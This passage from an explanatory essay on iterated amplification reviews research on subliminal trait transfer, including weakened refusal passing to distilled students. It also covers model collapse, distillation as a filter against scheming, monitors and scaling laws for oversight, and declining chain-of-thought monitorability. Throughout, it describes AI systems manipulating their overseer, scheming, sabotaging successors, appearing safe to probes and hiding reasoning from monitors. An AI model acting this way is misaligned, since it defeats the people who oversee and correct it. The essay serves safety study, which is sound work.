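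Tang and colleagues also tried distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Here a shared base gave no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the signal was in the probabilities for animal names, although none of the training text mentioned the target animal. Other work has passed preferences between model families through ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that such transfer is possible when the questions put to the teacher cover a broad range of subjects. An amplified team's answers would cover a very broad range, so the results on number sequences may understate how much would pass between networks with different bases.

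### How robust the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. They found that the effect peaked at an intermediate add-on size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, though in a model about a fortieth of the size. The effect may therefore be weak in the kind of training a developer would use for a new generation of models, but nobody can rule it out.

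The trait also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under an instruction that it was ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its preferences, compared with 13.0% under no instruction and 0.9% under Qwen's usual instruction. They treat this as evidence that the effect is fragile. An overseer who tests under one instruction can also miss a trait that appears almost every time under another.

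Favourite animals are harmless, but safety-relevant traits can pass in a similar way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering their internal activity. They had the weakened models answer harmless questions, trained students on up to 1,000 of these answers, and tested everyone on 100 harmful requests. To measure how much of the damage passed on, they divided the student's increase in harmful compliance by the teacher's:

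(student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher).

| Model and degree of weakening | Teacher complied | Student complied | Control student complied | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, moderate | 45% | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B, strong | 94% | 25% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, moderate | 59% | 25% | 6% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, strongest | 92% | 60% | 6% | 61% |

The training answers were ordinary prose, so they may have contained faint signs of a more compliant manner. Whether they did makes little difference for iterated amplification if the team can't see those signs.

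### What a shared base means for the loop

A developer who runs iterated amplification with language models would probably start every A[n] from the same pretrained model, because pretraining is expensive. The conditions for subliminal learning would then hold in every round. Filtering the team's answers for signs of a defect would not reliably keep it from passing to the next network, because answers on unrelated subjects, such as bus timetables, may carry it.

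In the 2018 procedure, A[n] writes only the sub-answers, while H' writes the final answer that the next network learns. If H' rewrites everything, some of A[n]'s hidden signal may disappear. But H' is also a network, and if it starts from the same base, its defects can pass to A[n+1]. No experiment has tested subliminal learning through a team. A developer could instead keep training one network from round to round, as the 2018 experiments did. A defect would then stay in the weights until training removed it, without needing to pass through the data.

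Good traits could pass from one network to the next in the same way. If A[n] is corrigible, even its answers about timetables might help make A[n+1] corrigible. This would support Christiano's hope, provided the first networks acquire the right disposition.

### Ten generations

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) observed that work on subliminal learning had looked at only one round of distillation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended this to ten rounds. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and used each to start a chain. In every generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen only on numbers from the previous model. They asked each model 20 questions about its choice of animal, three times each.

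| Generation | Answers mentioning owls | Internal shift towards owls, relative to the first teachers |
|---|---|---|
| First teachers | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.56 to 0.58 |

The original Qwen mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The third column comes from a probe, which measures how far a model's internal activity has moved from the original Qwen's in the direction that the owl-loving teachers moved. Most of the trait's decline came in the first generation, when the training material changed from text about owls to numbers. The trait then faded slowly, with the probe's readings fitting a curve that falls by only about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears.

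When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's usual instruction, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, yet the probe still found the shift on every question. When they added one of these models' internal shifts to the original Qwen, again without the instruction, it mentioned owls in 19% of its answers across the three chains. The models had kept a trait that didn't show in their own behaviour in that setting. But the researchers had to know what to look for, because they built the probe from the owl-loving teachers.

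These chains were not typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for having most of their answers pass the filter. Some other teachers produced so few usable number lists that their students would have had almost nothing to learn from. The chains also involved no amplification. Each model copied one predecessor, whereas combining five sub-answers into one would give the trait five chances to enter.

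### When habits grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied visible habits, such as flattery, contempt for people and a superstitious belief in luck. They trained a model to have one of seven traits, had it answer questions or write documents, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its output, and repeated the process. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

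A trait could persist for at least 20 rounds with enough data, but it usually faded with less. Traits grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs with documents, and often this was a chance result of one configuration. In one case, belief in luck grew after training on 24 initial examples but almost vanished with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated that run ten times from the same first model with new random choices, and the growth never recurred. Models in which a trait grew tended to become incoherent, and the one with the strongest belief in luck ended up writing little except emojis.

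Traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues trained on preferences, and in many runs the model stayed largely coherent. In each round, they trained the model to favour its most recent answers over the original model's, and continued from the current weights. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started from the original model.

Iterated amplification would combine these two ingredients if it trained one continuously updated network for the overseer's approval. However, the judge in Roe and colleagues' experiment automatically preferred the newest answers, which a careful team would not do. Their result applies most directly when the team shares the network's defect and so likes answers that display it. Starting each network from the original base would be an easy precaution, though each network would then have to relearn everything.

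Armstrong describes how selection by H could have a similar effect. Suppose H gives a question to several copies of A[n] and stops as soon as one offers an acceptable plan. Distillation then favours whatever gets H to accept a plan fastest. Armstrong expects that after a few rounds the networks will be extremely good at manipulating H, although nobody intended this and no single round looked dangerous.

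### Chains that forget their first teacher

Long before language models, researchers used chains of learners to study how languages change. In iterated learning, each person learns from examples produced by the previous one and then produces examples for the next. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains of ideal Bayesian learners. Such a learner has a prior, which is its degree of belief in each possible rule before it sees any examples, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

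p(rule | examples) ∝ p(examples | rule) × p(rule).

Suppose each learner picks a rule at random in proportion to these updated probabilities. As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner picks a given rule approaches that rule's prior probability, whatever the first teacher believed.

Take two rules, "mention doubts" and "leave doubts out". H follows the first, but the learners' prior gives it only a 20% chance. Each learner sees one example, which indicates the teacher's rule correctly 90% of the time. An example that mentions doubts raises the probability of the first rule to

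(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

An example without doubts lowers the learner's probability for the "mention doubts" rule to 2.7%, while an example with doubts raises it to 69%. The first learner, taught by H, therefore learns to mention doubts with probability 0.9 × 69% + 0.1 × 2.7%, or about 63%. The probability falls to 43% for the second learner, 32% for the third and 20%, which is the prior, for the tenth. More examples per round slow the drift but don't change where it ends. Learners who always choose the more probable rule can exaggerate the prior. If their prior for "mention doubts" were only 5%, one example could never make it the more probable rule, and they would all leave doubts out.

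When a network starts each round from the same base, the base's tendencies act much like a prior. This fits the chains of Vo and colleagues, in which a preference foreign to Qwen faded. Defects that the base doesn't have may fade in the same way, but so could corrigibility that H taught and the base lacked. A bias in the base itself would keep returning. Roe and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who proved in a Bayesian model that repeated training amplifies biases in the prior and found an example in language models' preference for answers of a certain length.

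Chains can also lose rare cases. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, which they called model collapse, in models trained on their predecessors' output. Suppose one answer in 10,000 deals with an unusual but important situation, such as a request to halt a project that is going well. If a round generates 20,000 answers, the chance that none of them covers it is (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. The next network's training data then contains no examples of it. If each network reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the chance that the case has been lost is about 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten. Corrigibility may depend heavily on such situations, because people rarely need to stop or correct a system that normally works.

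The usual remedy is to keep the original data. As Roe and colleagues summarise the research, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that mixing real data with the models' output can prevent collapse. Consider a chain of models that estimate a single number, such as the average delay on a bus line, and suppose each new batch of data adds an independent error with variance v. If each batch replaces the last, the total variance after n rounds is nv. If every batch joins the earlier ones, the error from batch i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, and the total is

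v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never reaches 1.65v.

### How far H anchors the chain

H supplies new decisions in every round, which looks like the fresh data that prevents collapse. In the example about doubts, if each learner has a 50% chance of learning from H instead of from its predecessor, the rate of mentioning doubts settles at 49%, compared with the prior's 20%. If the chance is 10%, the rate settles at 28%. Even when every learner learns directly from H, the rate is only 63%, because a single example isn't enough to overcome the prior.

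In iterated amplification, H directly supplies a far smaller share of the data, because H' does most of the answering. Developers can reuse H's transcripts, which should help preserve how H splits questions and combines answers. They can also keep correct answers to easy questions. But they have no original data on the hard questions, because no person could answer them. If A[n] gives biased forecasts, H may combine them carefully and still produce a biased plan.

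H's decisions also depend on the network. Armstrong points out that the phrasing of summaries can lead a person who relies on them to almost any decision. A bias shared by all the copies, together with influence over H, would be enough to cause this without a conspiracy among them. H's fresh input would then contain the network's defect, which would be attributed to H.

### Distillation as a filter

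Distillation might also remove defects, a possibility Ryan Greenblatt examines in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025). Suppose developers suspect a powerful model of scheming, meaning that it pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. They train a weaker, trusted model to imitate it. Imitation usually takes much less compute than the original training, so they can choose the examples carefully. If the powerful model learned to cheat on its training tasks, for example, they can select tasks where it doesn't cheat and discard any cheating that remains. The weaker model might then gain the powerful model's abilities without the scheming.

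Greenblatt calls this and related techniques mildly to moderately promising, but lists several ways the filter could fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle to detect. Good examples may still reveal enough about the teacher for the student to develop the same internal structure, a danger that subliminal learning illustrates. It may also be that training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce a schemer, whatever examples are used, in which case Greenblatt thinks the approach may be basically hopeless.

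A more speculative hope is that the student would imitate a range of possible schemers instead of becoming one consistent schemer. Some of these schemers would have worse plans, which people might catch. Greenblatt also suggests questioning the student during training, because at some point it may understand that an example contains sabotage but not yet have a motive to lie about it.

Existing experiments test parts of this idea, mostly by accident. König and colleagues' moderately weakened Llama complied with 45% of harmful requests and its student with only 5%, so distillation removed nearly all the damage. With the most strongly weakened Qwen, the same method passed most of the damage to the student. In Tang and colleagues' tests with numbers, switching to a different base model removed most of the preference. None of these teachers was a schemer trying to preserve its goals, so the experiments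 don't test the case Greenblatt worries about most.

The loop also makes filtering harder. Greenblatt's developers can leave out tasks that bring out bad behaviour, but A[n+1] has to train on every kind of question it will get from later teams. If people can't judge the answers, the team has to do the filtering, and in Rade's scenario the team has the same blind spot as the network. A student that starts from a trusted base would still be partly protected, but it would lose some of what H taught along with the defects.

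| Defect | Direction over rounds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trait hidden in unrelated answers, same base each round | Fades slowly in behaviour and persists internally | Ten generations, one harmless trait (Vo and colleagues) |
| Trait hidden in unrelated answers, different base | Probably fades faster, but can persist in richer forms of distillation | Single rounds only (Tang and colleagues) |
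| Weakened refusal of harmful requests | Unknown; between almost none and 61% passed on at moderate or stronger weakening | Single rounds only (König and colleagues) |
| Visible habit, imitation from a fresh base | Persists or fades, and rarely grows | Seven traits, up to 20 rounds or more (Roe and colleagues) |
| Visible habit that the judge favours, continual training | Grows | Four traits, with an artificial judge (Roe and colleagues) |
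| Bias already present in the base | Persists, and may grow | Mathematical models and a test on answer length |
| Loss of rare cases | Grows if new data replace old, but not if developers keep the original data | Experiments and theory on model collapse, without amplification |
| Flaw in hard answers that the team can't recognise | Unknown; grows in Rade's argument | No direct experiment |
| Deliberate scheming | Unknown | No direct experiment |

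## Whether each round can oversee the training of the next

A team can only filter out a defect that it notices. Christiano expects teams to notice defects because each network trains under a team that is smarter than it and already trustworthy. His argument works like a mathematical induction, which proves a claim for the first case and then shows that each case leads to the next:

1. A[n] is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what H wants.
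2. The team Amplify(H, A[n]) is therefore aligned too, and is smarter than A[n+1].
3. The team can see enough of A[n+1]'s reasoning to judge it.
4. So A[n+1] comes out of training aligned, and the argument repeats with A[n+1] in place of A[n].

In the first round, H has no useful helpers and must oversee a network alone. Christiano's supporters expect H to manage this because the first networks will be simple enough for a person to understand with good tools for reading their internals. Yudkowsky disagrees, arguing that a network must be very capable before it can help build safe successors, since a person with an IQ of 100 wouldn't build an aligned mind with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. If he is right, the first network capable enough to help would already be dangerous, and H would have to align it alone.

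The claim that the team is smarter than its trainee is more plausible, since the team can use many copies of A[n] and take much more time on a question, though a smart team can still be badly informed.

### What the overseer has to know

Christiano uses the example of an AI that defends a computer system against attackers. Its overseer can watch every bit it sends and still not know whether it is sending a routine update or leaking a password to a thief. If the AI knows and the overseer doesn't, training can't penalise the theft. Informed oversight therefore requires the overseer to detect any trouble the network causes deliberately, which means knowing what the network knows about its own actions.

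Giving a low score to every action that the overseer can't understand would rule out too much, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. A network trained on thousands of cities might learn that a certain arrangement of tram stops prevents delays, even though nobody can explain why. A later team might work out the reason, but by then its own trainee would be relying on subtler patterns. Actions also don't divide cleanly into those the overseer understands and those it doesn't, because it foresees only some of each action's consequences.

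The team may also be at a disadvantage because A[n+1] retains traces of every example it has trained on, while the team starts each new question with only what A[n] knows. Developers could let the team search the training data, but a pattern that is faint in each of a million examples is hard to find by searching.

### Inspection during training

Hubinger describes a version of the scheme in which the team supplies answers and also checks the network for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour every time the training target changes. The team uses transparency tools, which help people interpret a network's internal activity, and searches for inputs that make the network misbehave. If the team finds a problem, the developers can fix it or try another approach.

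The timing guarantees that the overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the network has learned to imitate, but not that it is stronger than the network itself. Hubinger points out that a network could become stronger than its targets by finding a much more compact way to do what they do, and distillation already requires some of this compression. Even a stronger overseer can miss a deception if hiding one is easier than finding it, which probably depends on how good the transparency tools are.

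Inspections also have to be frequent, because a network that has just begun to deceive may not yet be hiding it but might later obscure its reasoning. Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule deception out, such as myopia. A myopic network chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, and ignores the consequences, so it has no reason to mislead its overseer for later gain. The team would then need to verify only how the network chooses its answers and wouldn't have to recognise every possible deception.

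A network can also mislead the team without intending to. Training favours whatever scores well, so it may produce a line of reasoning about trams that happens to trigger a flaw in the team's judgment. A search for bad intentions would then find nothing. One proposed remedy is to save earlier versions of the network. When the team suspects a problem, it looks for the last version it could judge reliably and restarts training from there. By halving the range with each inspection, it can search 1,000 saved versions in about ten inspections. However, the team needs some reason to become suspicious. The remedy also assumes that training changes the network gradually, and a better training method might go straight to reasoning that triggers the flaw.

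Requiring networks to pass inspection may also slow developers too much. If ordinary training rarely produces networks transparent enough to pass, developers would keep rejecting them and fall behind less careful competitors.

### Training against the worst case

A network that passes every inspection can still fail on an input that nobody has tried. A failure on one input in a million barely changes average performance and has little effect on ordinary training, but that one bad answer could disable the system that would have corrected it.

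Christiano wants a network that never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that nobody could recover from even if it happened in the laboratory. It can still make ordinary mistakes, because developers can correct them by continuing to train it on the new kinds of questions that its own outputs lead to over time. The network can keep a wide margin of safety, for example by refusing any action that comes near the controls of its own training. He hopes that training can produce this margin without reducing performance much.

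Yudkowsky expects training by gradient descent to leave odd exceptions throughout what a network learns. An image classifier, for instance, can label a picture correctly and then mislabel an almost identical one altered to fool it. He expects powerful systems to run into such exceptions constantly, because effective plans are unusual and lead to unusual situations. Christiano guesses that image classifiers would resist these attacks if they were larger and trained on enough altered pictures. He thinks catastrophic failures are easier to prevent, because the network doesn't have to match a complicated boundary exactly.

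Adversarial training, the usual way to remove such exceptions, searches for inputs on which the network misbehaves and adds them to the training data. It can't cover every case. For example, a network might misbehave only after reading genuine news that its developers had lost control of their computers. Testers can write a fake report, but a capable network may recognise it as fake.

In what Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training, the team's assessment becomes part of the training signal. The network trains to reduce the sum

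(difference from the team's answers) + λ × (team's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The team can raise its estimate because of something it sees inside the network, without producing an input that triggers it. But a network can reduce the second term in two ways, by becoming safer or by looking safer to the team. The more heavily training relies on the estimate, the more it rewards both.

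Researchers disagree about how serious this is. In an online debate about alignment in late 2025, one participant predicted that if a model was already close to aligned, developers could train it largely against probes of its internal activity and other models' assessments without harm. A researcher at Anthropic thought developers might be able to reliably detect that a model was misaligned but have no way to fix it except by training against the signal they had used to detect it.

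### New tasks and new powers

Armstrong argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that even if oversight works and A[n+1] is as well behaved as A[n], this isn't enough, because almost every system is aligned only under certain conditions. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't affect which messages people send or receive. Call the tasks that A[n] performs T[n] and the courses of action open to it P[n]. An overseer might well be able to confirm that A[n+1] also behaves well on T[n] using P[n]. But for the scheme to work, A[n+1] must behave well on T[n+1] using P[n+1], where it does more and has more options, and A[n]'s good behaviour is no evidence that it will.

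A commenter on Armstrong's argument imagined that A[0] uses one watt of power, that nobody has trained it to conserve energy, and that each successor uses ten times as much. A[5] then uses 100 kilowatts, which an operator might not mind. A[10] uses 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large power stations produce. Each round treats energy the same way, and this becomes harmful only because of the scale.

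Armstrong also doubts that a team is aligned just because its members are. He imagines an AI that has to drive somebody to an important meeting and finds a pigeon in the road. Running it over may be acceptable if it is one of thousands in the city, but not if it is the last male passenger pigeon, so the AI needs the whole context to decide. Giving every helper that context would defeat the purpose of splitting up the task, and Armstrong thinks that specifying every trade-off in advance is as hard as the entire alignment problem. His example doesn't allow for a corrigible helper, which could stop and ask, but such a helper would still have to identify this pigeon as worth asking about.

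In a later discussion with Armstrong, Christiano strengthened the property that passes down the chain. In this stronger sense, an aligned network takes no unaligned actions and judges its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge its own successor. We can write this as a series of conditions, where C₀ means "behaves well" and Cₖ means "behaves well and approves only successors that meet Cₖ₋₁". For A[10] to behave well, A[9] must meet C₁, A[8] must meet C₂, and so on down to A[0], which must meet C₁₀.

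Armstrong accepts that this property passes from one round to the next, but finds it far less intuitive than the claim that a nice network can check whether its successor is nice. Developers can test C₀ by watching what a network does, and can partly test C₁ by giving the network successors with known faults to assess. They can't test C₁₀ this way, because it concerns judgments about networks that don't exist yet and will be more capable than any available for the test.

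He expects one of four outcomes for any proposed definition of alignment. It may fail to pass from one round to the next. It may already contain a full account of what people value, in which case the induction adds nothing. It may pass on but be too narrow to make a powerful system safe. The last outcome, which he thinks is the least likely, is that the induction works but is needed for only one or two rounds, perhaps to solve a few specific problems so that developers can then build a safe system directly.

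One reply is that these options make most sense if every network maximises a fixed measure of value. A network could instead aim to help people, recognise that it is unsure how best to do so, and keep asking them. It could continue this way for many rounds as it learned more about what they want. This is close to Christiano's idea of corrigibility. It avoids having to define human values at the start, but each team still has to tell whether a more capable network defers to people or only appears to.

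### A weak human among strong helpers

Rade makes a related objection that H's abilities stay fixed while the networks improve, so after enough rounds H is the weakest member of the team and relies on helpers that H can't assess. Armstrong compares H to a king with all-seeing ministers, who can steer the king while telling him only the truth.

The induction requires the team of H and copies of A[n] to be smarter than A[n+1], but H alone doesn't have to be. If one copy of A[n] writes a misleading summary, another can point this out, unless both have the same bias.

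Corrigible helpers would at least try to keep H well informed. According to a reply to Armstrong, the networks learn this attitude from H, so H has to have it first. An H who is a religious fanatic and helps users only to convert them will train helpers that do the same.

Armstrong doesn't think good intentions are enough, because "give H an accurate and informative summary" isn't a well-defined task. People's preferences are incomplete and contradict each other, so the order in which H learns the facts can determine what H ends up wanting. Christiano replied that he saw many possible concerns about relying on corrigibility but didn't immediately see why inconsistent values were one of them. A helper that leaves H in control doesn't have to resolve H's contradictions, but it does have to choose which facts to present first. H may decide differently about a transit plan if the summary opens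 with the cost rather than the shorter journeys.

### How success multiplies along a chain

Small rounds make each judgment easier because the trainee is only slightly more capable than its predecessor. But reaching a given capability takes more of them, which gives the induction more chances to fail. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives is about 99% after ten rounds, 90% after a hundred and 37% after a thousand.

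Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this trade-off. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo score, the rating used in chess, and the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_S − E_O)/400)),

where E_O is the overseer's score at the game and E_S is the other system's. Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it 9%.

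Each model also has a score for general ability, separate from its skill at the game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at the game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game. The slope can differ between overseeing and evading oversight. In a chain of n steps, the first overseer checks a slightly stronger system, which then oversees the next, and so on up to the strongest. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

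To see how the number of steps matters, suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. In the second column of this table, the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. In the third column, neither role has an advantage.

| Steps in the chain | Success, game favours the overseer | Success, even game |
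|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain of oversight steps helps only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight at equal ability, and even then too many steps do harm. If neither is easier, the overseer succeeds less than half the time at each step, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single large step is best. Christiano's induction therefore depends on the overseer keeping an advantage as the systems improve.

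Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games against each other. They measured general ability by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. They then used the fitted lines to calculate the chance that the best possible chain would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chain succeeds |
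|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program that passes its normal tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate overstates its advantage over the others, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Encouragingly, more capable judges in debate did better on the main set of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, because smarter attackers more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. Among the faults that worked, those written by smarter models were no harder to detect.

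These percentages don't predict how well iterated amplification would work. Nobody ran a whole chain; Engels and colleagues multiplied results from single steps and assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The overseers were single models, except in Mafia, and they judged what their opponents wrote or did without access to the opponents' internals. In iterated amplification, the overseer would be a large team that can inspect the network and shape its training from the start.

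The opponents also differed from A[n+1] in that they were instructed to evade oversight. The results therefore estimate how often a chain would catch systems that are already hostile, while the induction is meant to prevent a network from becoming hostile. If one trained network in ten were hostile and the team caught a tenth of those, 9% of rounds would end with an undetected hostile network, compared with 90% if every network were hostile. However, the games may be too favourable in another respect, because most paired different models, while a team built from A[n] may share its trainee's blind spots.

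### Models that already train other models

Developers have started to use AI systems to correct other AI systems. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described experiments from a fellowship programme at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The experiments covered ten failures, including flattery, deception and answering confidently without admitting uncertainty. The last of these resembles the missing doubts in Rade's scenario.

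Each failure had three to five benchmarks with automatic scoring. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed, then combined the shares with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4,

compared with an ordinary average of 0.57, so neglecting one benchmark is expensive. A method counted for nothing if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

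For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it kept its benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

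These experiments support the claim that a capable model can correct a less capable one. But in most of them, Claude Opus 4.8 was training models with two to seven billion parameters, which were never meant to become its successors. The rules also prohibited distilling the agents' own behaviour into the smaller model, the step that iterated amplification relies on. The experiments used benchmarks, not the agents' opinion of their work, to judge whether a method had succeeded.

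No such benchmark exists for most of the work that iterated amplification is meant for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns about these tasks, which it calls fuzzy and hard to supervise. Suppose an agent has to judge whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. People's approval of its report doesn't show that the report is correct. If the agent makes the same subtle mistake every time, training on approval won't remove it, and the mistake may contribute to a decision to release a misaligned model. Such a model could also be released if each report is sound but somebody combines them wrongly.

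Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions to the oversight problem. Developers can train agents on easier tasks and hope that good performance carries over to hard ones, or they can improve the training signal on hard tasks, for instance by splitting them into parts that people can supervise. Iterated amplification is a version of the second approach. It can't simply rely on automated researchers to solve its oversight problem, because their fuzzy work needs the same kind of oversight. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the longer account of the Anthropic experiments, acknowledges that the results may not extend to fuzzy research. The experiments also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

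### Does an aligned model N align model N+1?

The late 2025 debate was partly about this induction, applied to the models that companies release. The optimist argued that current models are already well aligned and can help align their successors. On this view, the new model is less capable than the old one for most of its training, so the old one can instil good values early and maintain them afterwards. The optimist added that each step is small and that developers can learn from their mistakes.

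The Anthropic researcher agreed that this was the main plan and gave it a reasonable chance, but said the company still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems. The researcher was most concerned about sabotage. A misaligned model that helps design its successor can align the successor with itself, in which case the induction would pass on the wrong goals just as well as the right ones. The misaligned model can then leave any attempt to take control to a later, more capable model.

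They also disagreed about whether the gap between one model and the next keeps increasing. The Anthropic researcher argued that it does, because capability grows exponentially. Another participant answered that this depends on the units, since the logarithm of a quantity that doubles every year rises by the same amount each year. On Elo-like scales, progress at the time looked roughly linear. For oversight, the relevant unit would be how reliably the older model can judge the newer one, which neither of them had measured.

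The same participant suggested that splitting up tasks could bridge the gap. Suppose a model completes tasks of a certain length half the time, and its successor does as well on tasks twice as long. If someone splits one of the longer tasks in half, the older model completes both halves with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, compared with the successor's 50% on the whole task, so it is not hopelessly behind. The Anthropic researcher objected that some tasks can't be split like this, and that overseeing a smarter system may be one of them.

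The optimist's main evidence was an earlier experiment in which people without specialist knowledge, helped by an AI model, answered questions better than either could alone. Critics pointed out that people and models of that time had different strengths. In one part of the experiment, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The model had read the whole story, but people were better at noticing when a passage didn't support the model's answer. People lose this advantage if models become better than them at everything. The overseer in iterated amplification is then supposed to have an advantage because it uses more copies and more time, which the experiment didn't test.

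### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Even a much larger team needs something to examine. The easiest evidence to check is a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, provided that text contains the reasoning that matters. The 2018 networks wrote no such text, so a team overseeing one of them would have had to interpret its weights and internal activity, which is far harder.

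Some of a model's thinking may never appear in words. Yudkowsky gives the example of Go, where a player who can only reason aloud and can't develop an intuition from playing will never be very good. An overseer who checks each written thought would miss the intuition. Participants in the 2025 debate disagreed about how much a model would need to write to carry out sabotage. The Anthropic researcher noted that a model could ruin an experiment by reversing a single sign, which takes little thought. Others replied that a model would have to plan more carefully, and so probably write more, if its developers repeated each other's experiments and set traps.

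Recent evidence suggests that models need to write down less of their reasoning as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make written reasoning less useful for monitoring a model: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first improves as a base model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next piece of text, falls. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that this correlation is strong. Since the main purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, ordinary progress also makes models better at solving problems without written reasoning.

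OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Iterated amplification trains on model-generated data in every round, so it could weaken this monitoring even if every network starts from the same base. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than expected.

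Training might reverse part of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. Suppose a model approves half of all transit plans and rejects the rest. Its reasoning carries one bit of information about the verdict if it always reveals the verdict, and none if it reads the same in both cases. The reward needs no correct answers and no monitor, so the model isn't trained against the people or programs that will later check it.

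Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, in one case because training had taught the model to hide things from it. Monitoring improved in all three. Unsafe answers also became easier to predict in models that nobody had altered in this way. In iterated amplification, such a stage could follow each distillation. But reasoning can predict a verdict perfectly without revealing the real reason for it. If a network always cites a plan's low cost before approving it, the team can predict the approval but may still not know why the network approves the plan.

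## Whether the later system is made of parts or of agents

How much a network's real reasons matter depends on whether the loop produces a system of parts or of agents. If a fifth-round team is made of parts, each copy of A[4] only answers its question, and H can treat it like a calculator that is sometimes wrong. The copies may instead be agents, meaning systems that choose their outputs to advance some aim of their own that persists across tasks. H would then have to consider what aim each answer was meant to serve.

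A system can be made of agents at one level and of parts that aren't agents at another. A company consists of people, who are agents, and a person consists of cells, which aren't. The question therefore applies separately to the nodes and to the whole team.

### Four tests

An experimenter could run four tests to tell parts from agents:

1. The message test: do the messages between nodes explain the final answer? The experimenter changes one sub-answer and checks whether the final answer changes as the decomposition implies.
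2. The aim test: do a node's outputs serve an aim beyond its question? The experimenter repeats a question but adds something irrelevant to it, for example that a high passenger forecast will lead the city to use the network more widely. A part gives the same forecast as before.
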